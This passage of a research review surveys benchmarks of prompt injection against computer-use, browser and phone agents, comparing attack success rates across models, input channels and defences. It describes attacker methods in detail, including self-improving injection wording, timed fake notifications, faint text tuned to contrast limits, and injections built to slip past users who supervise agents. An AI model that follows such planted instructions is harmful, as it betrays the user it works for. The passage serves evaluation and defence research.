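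An earlier benchmark, OS-Harm (2025) by Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, also covers injections on the desktop. Like RedTeamCUA, it builds on OSWorld, adding tasks that test injection, misuse by the user and misbehaviour by the model. Liao, Jones and colleagues criticize it for using a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded, because the injection could mislead that model as well. Its browser also has access to the live web, which limits the attacks researchers can test safely.

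### RedTeamCUA from start to finish

Liao, Jones and colleagues then selected 50 cases that had fooled agents most often and tested newer agents on them from the beginning, so the agents also had to find the right page. The table gives the number of cases with each outcome.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Failed to reach the injection | Recognized the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 15 | 0 |
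| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 (83%) | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 | 25 |

Attacks succeeded equally often against Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.6, but for different reasons. Sonnet 3.7 often failed to find the page or finish the attacker's task. Opus 4.6 could do both, but it recognized half of the injections and kept to the user's request. Attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Opus 4.5 because it had most of Opus 4.6's ability but lacked its caution.

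The researchers chose these cases for their high success rates, so the percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary injection would succeed. Anthropic has since replaced all four models. The *RedTeamCUA* abstract on the conference's website gives a maximum of 50% for these tests and doesn't include the 83%.

### An attacker that learns from failure

RedTeamCUA's injections use a fixed template with conspicuous claims of importance, which newer models have learned to treat as suspect. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the attacker can improve the wording. It used 50 randomly chosen forum cases from RedTeamCUA, a different set from the 50 high-risk cases above. The randomly chosen cases involve only two user tasks, setting up a browser extension and creating a terminal shortcut.

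In SIR, a language model writes a forum comment for each case. If the attack fails, the model reviews the record of the run, including any reasoning the agent revealed, and identifies why the attack failed. It then adds a general lesson to a shared list for use in later attempts on any case. An attack counts as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal and finishes the user's task in the same run.

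| Agent | Fixed template, one attempt | SIR without lessons, up to 10 attempts | SIR with lessons, up to 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

For Gemini, the 0%, 8% and 28% are 0, 4 and 14 cases out of 50, and the 95% interval for the 28% is 17.5% to 41.7%. The increase from 0% to 8% could be partly due to the extra attempts. The increase from 8% to 28% is better evidence of learning, because both versions of SIR were limited to ten attempts.

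On their project page, Xiong and colleagues show Gemini's rate rising from 8% without feedback to 14%, 20% and then 28% over three rounds. The 8% is a baseline from the separate experiment without lessons, not the first round of the learning process.

An attacker who can't see how a victim's agent responds to failed attacks could practise on their own copy of an agent and use the lessons in later attacks. Xiong and colleagues tested this with 50 new cases about installing a software package, allowing one attempt per case and no further learning. The lessons raised the attack success rate from 6% to 26% on Gemini, from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8 and from 28% to 48% on Opus 4.6. All the cases used forum comments, so the lessons may not transfer to emails or documents.

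One lesson was to write a comment that predicted an error the agent would really encounter and presented the harmful action as the solution, because the comment seemed more credible once the error appeared. Most of the successful attacks also left little reason for suspicion, because Gemini completed the user's task in 14 of the 16 cases in which it achieved the attacker's goal.

Better wording would not help an attacker if the model choosing the actions never received the attacker's text. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) built a system that hides the screen from this model by default and reveals only the parts that outsiders can't influence. The system treats even the time of a forum post as untrusted, because the person posting chose when to post. A second model, which can't click or type, reads the hidden parts. The system passes information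 from those parts to the first model only after checking it against a trusted source.

On a set of RedTeamCUA tasks, an agent with this protection completed 86.2% of the users' tasks and no attack succeeded. An earlier design, which kept the main model from seeing the screen, completed 18.5%. The protection depends on a list of websites and contacts that the user trusts, and it doesn't stop attackers who take over one of them.

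### Messages and files on phones

Tests on phones cover a wider range of injection sources. MobileWorldSafety has 142 tasks in 13 Android apps, with injections in messages, web pages, social media posts, stored files, calendar entries and responses from external tools. The user's request is harmless in every task.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested six agents and found attack success rates ranging from 40.4% for MAI-UI-8B to 66.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 47.5%. These rates include attacks that the agent only partly carried out, and exclude runs in which it never reached the injection. MAI-UI-8B failed to reach it in 53 of the 142 tasks, so its rate covers a smaller and probably easier set of tasks.

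Injections in emails and text messages worked well against all four general-purpose models, while those in tool responses were the least effective against every agent. Chen, Li and colleagues think direct messages carry an implicit authority that agents rarely question. Liao, Jones and colleagues suggested something similar about workplace chat.

A warning in the system prompt to distrust such content reduced the attack success rate from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. However, the number of tasks in which the agent resisted the attack but failed to do what the user wanted rose from 2 to 20 for Qwen and from 5 to 19 for Gemini.

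### Notifications on phones

MobileWorldSafety leaves out notifications, which, unlike the other sources, can appear while the agent is doing something unrelated. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent Android agents text messages during 61 easy tasks, with notifications that claimed the agent's task was finished.

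GPT-4o treated the message as true in 59% of tasks when it received screenshots, with or without a text list of the screen's elements. With only the text list, the rate was 29%. Telling the agent to ignore unrelated notifications had little effect on how many tasks it completed.

The researchers also exploited the delay between when the agent observes the screen and when it acts. The models took about 3 to 12 seconds on average to choose an action, while a notification took about 1.2 seconds to appear. A tap meant for a button could therefore land on a notification that had just covered it. In the experiment, the notification and the model's reasoning started at the same moment, but a stranger sending a text message would normally have to guess the timing.

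The study's headline success rate of 93% comes from combining both attacks against GLM-4V-Plus, an older model that completed only 13% of its tasks without an attack. GPT-4o's highest rate under the combined attack was 72%. The consequences were mild because the message only told the agent to stop. It even raised the completion rate of some weaker agents by ending a loop of unnecessary actions. These results are poor evidence that a notification could make an agent send private files to a stranger.

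*GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests more harmful outcomes, including fraud and leaks of private information. Of its 110 cases, 75 use fake text-message notifications or windows that cover part of the screen. A helper app on the phone displays them when the agent takes a particular action, such as opening an app. This lets the attacker time the attack precisely, but it assumes that the attacker's software is already on the phone.

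The attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 16.4% of cases, excluding those in which GPT-5 failed for unrelated reasons. The rates for the other agents ranged from 40% to about 56%. These figures also include 24 cases in which the user makes a harmful request and 11 in which sensitive information is already on the phone, so they do not measure the effect of notifications alone.

In *Not an A11y* (2026), the user asks the agent to inspect recent notifications, which gives it a reason to read the planted one. *MobileProbe* (2026) uses a language model to write notifications that fit what the agent is doing and to revise them after failures. An outside sender would rarely know enough about the user's task to tailor notifications this way.

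### Notifications on desktops

Few published experiments directly test whether desktop agents obey notifications, and results from phones may not apply to desktops. Chen, Hu and colleagues found that a notification covered 13.4% of a phone's screen but only 1.2% of a 14-inch laptop's. A desktop notification is therefore much less likely to cover the button an agent needs. DTap mentions system notifications among the things a Windows agent must interpret, but describes planting its instructions in files, tool outputs and configuration entries.

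The closest test is in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), where a new window appears after the agent looks at the screen but before it clicks. A full-screen window intercepted the click because it covered the agent's target, but a banner in the corner did not because it was too far away. The experiment measures where the click lands, not whether the agent follows a notification's text. The attacker also needs a program that can open windows on the user's machine.

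An attacker without such a program could still send an email or chat message and rely on the user's own software to display a preview. RedTeamCUA's chat results show that agents can follow harmful instructions in messages, but those agents had opened the chat to look for advice. An agent working on a spreadsheet has less reason to act on a message that appears in the corner of the screen.

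## How the observation channel changes measured vulnerability

The same planted sentence can reach an agent as pixels, text or both, and the attack success rate (ASR) often changes with the channel. In published tests, adding text to screenshots made most agents safer, adding screenshots to text made no clear difference, and turning text into pictures made many models much safer. These results seem to conflict partly because ASR depends on several steps, and changing the channel can affect each step differently.

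### Four steps behind one number

For a written injection to work, it has to be in the observation, the model has to read it, the agent has to start on the attacker's task, and the agent has to finish. The ASR is the product of the chances of passing each step:

ASR = P(present) × P(read | present) × P(attempt | read) × P(complete | attempt)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(read | present) is the share of injections in the model's observation that the model reads. The formula does not fit images that steer a model through tiny pixel changes, because they contain nothing to read.

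Suppose researchers test the television seller's request for a phone number 100 times on an agent that sees screenshots and 100 times on one that receives the accessibility tree. In this invented example, the following numbers of runs pass each step:

| Step | Screenshot | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| The request is in the observation | 80 | 100 |
| The model reads it | 60 | 100 |
| The agent starts on the attacker's task | 30 | 25 |
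| The agent finishes it | 15 | 15 |

Both agents had an ASR of 15%, but the screenshot agent acted on half of the requests it read and the tree agent on a quarter. If the harness scrolled so that the request was always in view, the screenshot agent's ASR would rise to about 19% (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5) with no change in the model.

Whether an injection appears in what the agent observes depends mostly on the harness, and sometimes on the experimenter. WAInjectBench, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, lists the observations that each known attack reaches. For the pop-ups that Zhang, Yu and Yang drew onto screenshots, the list includes the screenshot, the accessibility tree and the text version of the numbered labels, but not raw HTML. An agent that read only HTML would therefore have shown no vulnerability in that experiment, however susceptible it was to injections it could read.

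An agent can miss an injected instruction in a screenshot because the letters are too small, or in an accessibility tree because the line is one of thousands. The channel can also change how often the agent tries to follow an instruction it has read, because the model gives more weight to text than to words in a picture, or because the picture shows that the words are in an advertisement.

Whether an attack is completed depends on how easily the agent can act. In an extreme case from *DECEPTICON*, the benchmark of dark patterns, the model GLM-4.5V received only the coordinates of clickable elements. Dark patterns worked in 6.7% of tasks, but the model completed none of the tasks. With the accessibility tree, it completed 41.7% of tasks and the dark patterns worked in 45.0%. With screenshots and numbered labels, it completed 46.7% and the dark patterns worked in 65.0%. *DECEPTICON* does not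 test prompt injection, and some of its designs may rely on size and colour, which the accessibility tree leaves out.

### Adding an accessibility tree to screenshots

In RedTeamCUA's main desktop experiment, Liao, Jones and colleagues gave agents only screenshots. They also tested the agents with screenshots plus an accessibility tree. The table shows the percentage of attacks that worked in at least one of three runs.

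| Agent | ASR, screenshot | ASR, tree added | Attempt rate, screenshot | Attempt rate, tree added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.19 | 54.17 | 92.45 | 79.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 41.37 | 33.02 | 64.27 | 48.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 39.33 | 33.49 | 58.99 | 46.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer-use version | 31.21 | 16.43 | 74.43 | 58.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer-use version | 42.93 | 38.68 | 64.39 | 53.77 |
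| Operator, with every check approved | 30.89 | 20.66 | 47.84 | 33.80 |
| Operator | 7.57 | 8.45 | 14.06 | 11.74 |

The attempt rate fell for every agent, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell for every agent except Operator. Operator's ASR rose slightly because it completed a larger share of the attacks it attempted.

The rise is probably noise. The percentages with the tree all give whole numbers of successful attacks if there were 212 to 216 cases, while those for screenshots fit about 830 cases. Operator's 8.45% would then be only 18 successful attacks, so a difference of 0.9 percentage points could easily arise by chance.

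The smaller sample also makes the main result harder to interpret, because the runs with the tree probably included only one of the four versions of each of RedTeamCUA's 216 goal combinations. The version can matter a lot. With every check approved, attacks on Operator succeeded 41.4% of the time when the user's request was general and 21.1% when it was specific. If the runs with the tree used mostly specific requests, that could explain part of the fall.

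Liao, Jones and colleagues suggest that the extra text helps agents recognize an injection, but their detection test offers little support for this. When they asked three OpenAI models only to find the injections, the tree worked better than the screenshot for one model, worse for another and equally well for the third.

The tree also made agents worse at the user's own task. During these attacks, the computer-use version of Sonnet 3.7 completed 84.4% of the users' tasks with the tree and 96.2% without it. Operator's rate fell from 76.8% to 60.6% with the tree. The agents had only ten steps, so one that worked more slowly with the tree would also finish fewer attacks. That may be why the computer-use version of Sonnet 3.5 completed 28% of the attacks it attempted with the tree, down from 42% without it. Slowness is a less convincing explanation for the lower attempt rates, because every run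 started on the page with the injection.

### Adding screenshots to an accessibility tree

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, added the channels in the opposite order. Their benchmark uses copies of six websites, including Amazon, Gmail and Google Calendar. The attacker replaces some text that users can edit, such as the location of a calendar event, with a persuasive message and a button or link. The attack succeeds if the agent clicks the button or link, which leads to a site the attacker controls.

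The benchmark pairs each of 18 user tasks with each of 35 messages, for 630 cases. Each message uses one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority or scarcity, and one of five techniques for manipulating language models. Six models that received only the accessibility tree clicked in 25% of cases on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

To check their choice of channel, Korgul and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the calendar site with and without screenshots. It clicked in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) with the tree alone and 11 of 105 (10.5%) with screenshots added. The difference is not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out an effect. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 10, which is compatible with screenshots doubling the rate.

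Gemini also completed only 12.5% of the users' tasks with the tree alone and 8.6% with the tree and screenshots, so we can infer little from its results about competent agents. It had the tree in both conditions, so we also can't tell how it would behave with screenshots alone.

Small changes within a single channel had much larger effects. In a controlled test on the email site, Gemini clicked 66% of the planted buttons but only 9% of the planted links. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 46% and 6%. Rewording the messages to mention the user's task raised the average rate on one calendar task from 3.3% to 18.6%. Anyone who changed a link into a button while also changing the channel could easily confuse the two effects.

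### One model in two harnesses

Cao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on VPI-Bench both as a computer-use agent, which saw only screenshots, and as a browser-use agent, which also received page elements. Each cell lists the attempt rate, then the ASR, both in percent.

| Platform | Computer-use agent | Browser-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 47.8 / 31.7 | 100 / 100 |
| Booking | 59.4 / 36.7 | 100 / 98.3 |
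| BBC | 19.4 / 16.7 | 100 / 96.5 |
| Messenger | 59.0 / 46.2 | 23.3 / 16.7 |
| Email | 38.5 / 37.2 | 41.7 / 36.7 |

The same model was far more vulnerable to pop-ups as a browser-use agent and to chat messages as a computer-use agent. The list of page elements may not explain both differences, because the two versions also had different tools and faced different cases. Only the computer-use agent's cases required access to the whole machine.

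Anthropic's computer-use harness also had a built-in defence against prompt injection, which the browser-use harness lacked. Cao and colleagues cite this defence to explain the lower rates for computer-use agents, but it can't explain the Messenger results, where the defended agent did worse. The Messenger figures come from 13 computer-use cases and 10 browser-use cases, so the reversal could be due to differences between the two sets of cases.

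In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), ChatGPT agent ignored planted instructions in 99.5% of cases with its text browser and 95% with its visual browser. This tenfold difference in failures can't be attributed to the browser alone, because the text cases were synthetic, while the visual ones came from scenarios that testers had found by attacking the system and were probably harder.

### The same words as text and as a picture

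Two papers from late 2026 come closer to isolating the channel's effect because they keep the words the same and change only their form. Both use documents or tool outputs, not live interfaces.

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) propose a defence called Pictionary. It turns all untrusted text, such as an email the agent has fetched, into a picture of black letters on a white background. The user's request stays as text.

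The study tested ten models on two benchmarks with seven fixed attack templates. DirectInject, which uses documents supplied by the user, counts an attack as successful if the model calls the attacker's chosen tool, whatever arguments it supplies, so its attack success rate (ASR) is closer to an attempt rate. AgentDojo, which uses agents that handle banking, travel and workplace tasks, counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's goal is achieved. The table shows the change in ASR from text to image for six of the models, in percent.

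| Model | DirectInject | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 → 0.0 | 29.2 → 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 → 7.1 | 50.8 → 12.3 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4 → 58.9 | 60.8 → 22.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 → 55.4 | 83.1 → 41.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 → 64.3 | 32.3 → 23.8 |

Across all ten models, the ASR fell wherever it was not already zero.

The protection was less consistent against attackers who could adapt. The researchers pooled attacks from two automated methods and from seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the task. They counted a case as compromised if any of these attacks worked. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, pictures lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's ASR from 97.6% to 9.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's only from 100% to 97.8%. The two strongest models gained little. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 14.3% to 11.9% and GPT-5.5 from 19.0% to 16.7%,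 which appears to be a difference of one case each.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* that the protection also depends on what the attacker asks for. They planted commands in 191 documents and asked six models questions about the documents. The commands told the model to add a marker after its answer, put the answer in a particular format, or replace it with a fixed phrase. The table shows the change in ASR from text to page image for four models, in percent.

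| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 → 5.0 | 71.7 → 11.4 | 98.7 → 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 → 47.3 | 97.9 → 59.8 | 30.6 → 0.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 → 0.0 | 72.1 → 0.0 | 29.5 → 1.1 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 5.1 → 0.0 | 0.9 → 0.0 |

Page images stopped nearly all attacks on Qwen in tests with markers but few in tests with replacement, so using only one kind of test would give a misleading picture of how well they protect it. Haiku 5.5 had little room to improve because it rarely followed the commands even when they appeared as text.

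Increasing the font size from 20 to 32 and widening the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels each raised Qwen's ASR for replacement by more than 25 percentage points. A harness that shrinks its screenshots may therefore weaken some injections by accident. The lowest-resolution images also made Qwen worse at answering the user's question.

In 90 of the documents, Liu and colleagues moved the command to its own page and worded it to refer to the question. Qwen then added the requested text in 51% to 59% of image cases, depending on the text, compared with 5% in the main experiment.

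Extra attempts helped the attacker too. With one command, Qwen added the marker 37.4 percentage points less often for images than for text. With up to eight differently worded commands, the gap shrank to 3.3 points. Gemini's gap also largely closed for marker and formatting commands, but not for replacement commands. For GPT-5-nano, the gap remained significant for every type of command, regardless of the number of attempts.

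### Reading a command and obeying it

A command in a picture can fail because the model cannot read it, or because the model reads it but doesn't follow it. In the first case, a sharper image or a model that reads images better will remove the protection.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models favor instructions given as text or as pictures, using 21 pairs of harmless instructions that conflict, such as replying "HELLO" or "GOODBYE". When six models received a single instruction, they followed it almost every time in either form, so they could clearly read the pictures. When they received one instruction as text and the conflicting one as a picture, they followed the text more often. The ratio was about 2 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 to 1 for Kimi-K2.6.

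Liu and colleagues asked models to transcribe planted commands and, in separate runs, recorded whether the models obeyed them. When commands to add a marker appeared in page images, Gemini transcribed 91% of them correctly but obeyed only 38%. It obeyed 91% when the commands appeared as text. Difficulty reading the images may still explain part of the difference between images and text for GPT-5-nano, which transcribed 52% of these commands from images and 77% from text.

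Transcription is an imperfect test of reading. When Qwen was asked to transcribe 90 text commands telling it to replace its answer, it obeyed 89 of them instead of copying them out. It therefore scored only 1% on transcription, although it must have read the commands to obey them.

Two further experiments avoid this problem. In one, the researchers ran character-recognition software on the page images and gave Qwen the resulting text without correcting its mistakes. Qwen obeyed 41.8% of the commands to add a marker or change the format when given this text, compared with 1.1% when given the images and 71.0% when given the original text.

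In the other, they left the page unchanged and had the user permit or forbid the model to follow instructions in the document. With permission, Gemini obeyed every command in both forms. Its low rates for images without permission therefore reflected whose instructions it would follow. GPT-5-nano also obeyed more often with permission, but still responded much less to images.

Training probably accounts for much of this difference. Developers mainly use text examples to teach models to follow instructions, while images usually appear in training as things to describe. Zhang and colleagues compared four open models before and after instruction training. For Qwen3.5-9B, the training raised the ASR of text injections from 2.4% to 69.0%, but raised the ASR of image injections only from zero to 4.8%. They then trained three models on harmless instructions written in images, and the ASR of image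 injections rose by 13 to 19 percentage points.

Text and image injections also work differently inside a model. Liu and colleagues prevented the rest of Qwen's input from drawing on the part that held the command to add a marker. For text, the success rate fell from 90.6% to zero. For images, it fell only from 53.1% to 46.9%, and it reached zero only when they blocked the whole page. The component that processes images seems to spread a command across the page before the language model receives it, so a defence that ignored only the suspicious region after that step would probably fail.

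### Why the results point in different directions

The two findings are compatible because Pictionary replaces text with an image, while RedTeamCUA keeps the image and adds text. An agent with both channels receives the injection twice, along with a structured description of the surrounding page. A model could give more weight to commands in text than to commands in images and still use the extra text to detect that something is wrong.

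The type of request may also matter. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) examined harmful requests from the user, where the safe response is to refuse, and reported that moving the whole request from text into an image raised the rate of harmful answers by 11.6 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is consistent with their own results, because models are less inclined to obey instructions in images and also less inclined to refuse harmful ones.

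If so, the effect of a channel should depend on how harmful the injection looks. Many of RedTeamCUA's injections are instructions to do obvious damage, such as deleting a system folder, and adding text might help an agent refuse them. Liu and colleagues planted mostly harmless commands, so refusal matters less and text is the stronger form of attack. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Pictionary also reduced attacks with harmful goals, such as transferring money.

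Unlike a model that answers questions about a document, an agent that operates a screen also has to act on what it sees, including buttons and messages that tell it what to do next. With screenshots alone, GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 92% of RedTeamCUA's cases, so text in the images clearly had a lot of influence. Zhang and colleagues expect training on screens to shrink the gap between text and images, and state that Pictionary does not protect agents against injections already in a screenshot, so their results are a poor reason to prefer a screenshot-only agent.

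### What a fair test would require

A fair test would change only the channel and keep the words, exposure and harness the same. Researchers could load each page once and capture its screenshot and accessibility tree at the same moment. They would then have to check, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues did for BrowseSafe++, that the conversion had not removed or altered the injection. BrowseSafe++ also includes a copy of each page without the injection. Running the agent on such copies would show how well it does the user's task in each channel, and whether it sometimes takes the attacker's chosen action even without the injection.

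To make exposure equal, every run should begin on the page with the injection, and the tree should cover only the part of the page shown in the screenshot. The injected text must also be legible after the harness resizes the image.

The model, instructions, tools, defences and step limit should be identical too. Clicking is the hardest part to match, because an agent can choose an element by its number in a tree but usually has to give coordinates for a screenshot. One solution is to have the model describe its target in words in both cases and use the same separate program to turn the description into a click.

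The test needs runs with the screenshot alone, the tree alone and both together. It also needs runs in which the injection appears twice in the tree, since an agent with both channels gets two copies. Repetition alone can affect ASR. When Liu and colleagues used two copies of a formatting command instead of one, Qwen's ASR for images rose by 24.4 percentage points.

Researchers could measure each of the four terms by saving what the model received, testing reading in separate runs so that the question doesn't alert the agent, and recording attempts and completions separately. The reading test should include the user's permission to follow the page, because a model can fail to transcribe text for reasons other than being unable to read it. Knowing whether the model recognizes the injection as an attack would also help, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that some models flagged an injection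 when asked to look for one and then followed the same injection during a task.

Each case needs several runs and several wordings. Korgul and colleagues describe two runs with the same setup in which Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked a planted link once and dismissed it as a distraction the other time. Small differences also require large samples. If the true rates were the 8.7% and 10.5% they measured, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require roughly 4,000 independent runs in each condition. Using the same cases in every condition would probably reduce that number, because researchers could compare each case with itself across conditions.

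## Whether a person would notice the attack

An injection that would work on an agent can still fail if a person sees it first. If the television seller plants a sentence in a listing, the user might see it while watching the agent, other shoppers might report it, or the shop's moderators might remove it. An automated filter might also reject the listing before anyone reads it.

An injection that a person can't see, such as white text on a white background, can still be visible to a filter that reads the page's code. A photo with small pixel changes may get past both. In WAInjectBench, Liu and colleagues compared detection tools and found that they largely missed attacks with imperceptible changes or no explicit instructions.

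A moderator can study a suspicious listing for several minutes, while a user watching the agent may see the page for only a few seconds.

### What papers mean by "stealthy"

Researchers use "stealthy" to mean different things. *WebTrap* (2026) calls an attack on browser agents stealthy if the agent also completes the user's task in the same run, so the user gets the expected result.

The public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* instead judged the agent's final response to the user. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and left no clue in that response. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and a planted marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. The organizers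 chose this test because users tend to read only the final response, and the full log is usually too long to check. Seven of the 41 scenarios checked only the agent's actions, so successful attacks there were not necessarily concealed.

Either definition allows the planted text to be in large red letters. In research on faint text and pixel changes, by contrast, an altered page counts as stealthy if it looks normal, even if the agent then does something the user would notice at once, such as opening an unfamiliar website.

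### Whether anyone is watching

Cao and colleagues grant that people would usually spot the instructions in VPI-Bench easily, but they assume that the user hands over the task without supervising it. Faint text and small pixel changes are useful to an attacker mainly if somebody might look at the screen.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company try Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a computer-use agent. Eight wanted to do something else while the agent ran and review its work afterward. For these users, it hardly matters whether an injection was visible during the run, because they can only catch the attack from its results or from the record the agent leaves.

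Even when the user is away, a visible attack can be noticed because other people read public pages. Shoppers would see a pop-up asking for bank details on a large shop's site, and it probably wouldn't stay up long. An attacker has less reason to hide an injection in an email, which has no other readers to report it, or on their own site, which has no independent moderators, provided the agent reads the injection before the user does.

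### Contrast ratios and pixel limits

Faint text has a standard measure. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which W3C publishes to make websites usable by people with disabilities, define the contrast ratio between two colours as

(*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

where *L*₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one. Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. To calculate it, divide each of the colour's red, green and blue values by 255 to get *c*, then convert each *c* to ((*c* + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4. (Very dark values use *c* / 12.92 instead.) The luminance is then 0.2126*R* + 0.7152*G* + 0.0722*B*, where *R*, *G* and *B* are the converted values.

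Suppose the seller writes the planted sentence in #F0F0F0, a very light grey, on a white background. All three colour values are 240, so *c* is about 0.941 and the luminance is about 0.871. The contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.921, or about 1.14 to 1. The guidelines recommend at least 4.5 to 1 for text of ordinary size. White text on a white background, which Brave's researchers used against Comet, has a ratio of 1 to 1.

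The 4.5 minimum is a standard for comfortable reading, so text below it is not necessarily hidden. Most people can read mid-grey text (#999999) on white, which has a ratio of about 2.8 to 1. The formula also uses only two colours and leaves out letter size, screen brightness and how long the person looks. A photograph has no single background colour to put into the formula.

The common limit on pixel changes, 16 out of 255 for each colour value, is an even rougher guide to what people see. The seller's #F0F0F0 text differs from white by only 15, so a whole sentence in that colour would satisfy the limit. Changes of the same size scattered across a photo of a forest would also satisfy it, but people are much more likely to notice letters on a blank background than slight noise among leaves.

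### How MIRAGE compares with other attacks

*MIRAGE*, which hides its changes in an advertisement or product photo, reports two image scores and a test with people. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. Total variation measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, so visible noise raises it. Lower scores are better for the attacker on both. In the test, people saw two screenshots, one from MIRAGE and one from another attack, and chose which looked malicious. The last column shows how often they picked the other attack.

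| Attack | LPIPS (× 100) | Total variation (× 100) | Picked over MIRAGE as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebInject, rebuilt | 27.5 | 6.6 | 55 of 60 |
| EIA, without its code changes | 20.9 | 3.5 | 58 of 60 |
| Pop-up | 9.3 | 4.1 | 52 of 60 |
| MIRAGE | 6.8 | 3.7 | Not applicable |

LPIPS is a poor guide to which attack a person would notice. The pop-up is a box of visible text, yet its LPIPS score is about a third of WebInject's, and people picked the two attacks at similar rates. The EIA row is also misleading, because this version put visible text on the screenshot, while the original attack worked best with transparent fields.

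Thirty people each compared ten pairs of screenshots. Across the five rival attacks, the paper's table shows 22 of 300 votes for MIRAGE as the more suspicious, although the text gives 8. Both numbers are low, but every pair contained two attacks and no clean page, so the test doesn't establish whether a user who saw MIRAGE alone would miss it. It shows only that MIRAGE looks less suspicious than its rivals.

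The researchers acknowledge that their altered patches can be noticeable on simple, light-coloured backgrounds. This could seriously limit the television seller, since product photos often have plain white backgrounds.

### Making text harder to see

Faint text is also harder for models to read. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Image-based Prompt Injection* by writing instructions into ordinary photographs and giving them to GPT-4 Turbo with no other text. The instructions told the model to output a fixed phrase instead of describing the photo. In bright purple letters, they succeeded in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the wording.

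The researchers then shrank the eight most effective wordings, still in purple. The average success rate was 37.9% at 30% of the original font scale, 10% at 20% scale, and zero at 10% scale.

They also tried three ways of matching the letters to the photo:

| Colour of the letters | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Each pixel slightly different from the photo beneath it | 10% |
| Each letter close to the average colour behind it | 25% |
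| All letters in one colour, close to the average of the whole region | 64% |

The attack reached the 64% success rate only when the letters were 20 levels brighter than the region's average and the instruction named objects in the photo. With no difference in brightness, the same instruction succeeded in 18% of cases. One of the paper's examples of a 20-level difference, dark grey on slightly darker grey, has a contrast ratio of about 1.3 to 1.

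For placement, Nagaraja and colleagues favoured large, evenly textured areas such as pavement or water. They report that the top right and bottom middle of the photo worked best, but don't give rates for each position.

The paper describes the text as nearly invisible but includes no test of whether people could see it. The colouring method it calls imperceptible was the least successful. The results come from an old model with no competing request from a user, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. A newer model might read fainter text, which would help the attacker, but it might also be less likely to obey it.

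### Experiments with people who supervise agents

There is little direct evidence on whether a person supervising an agent would notice an attack. The following experiments test related abilities, such as spotting a compromised agent or an ordinary mistake. None measured how many people noticed planted text while watching a live agent encounter it on its screen.

The largest study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), had 303 people work with compromised agents in nine realistic scenarios. In one, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV biased the agent's recommendation. The researchers avoided prompting participants to think about security. Only 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive AI risks. Participants gave the agent tasks in a chat window and could open the relevant files or inbox. The results therefore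 show how rarely people detect an attack from the agent's work, as they would have to when they return to an agent they left running.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to live supervision. Each of its 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that the websites contained dark patterns. To supervise, participants watched a recording of Operator and could pause it or skip the rest if they disagreed with what Operator was doing.

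The study covered 16 dark patterns. In its table, supervised runs avoided the pattern more often than people working alone in ten cases, equally often in four and less often in two, although according to the text 14 improved. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, and some of the improvement may be due to Operator's own caution.

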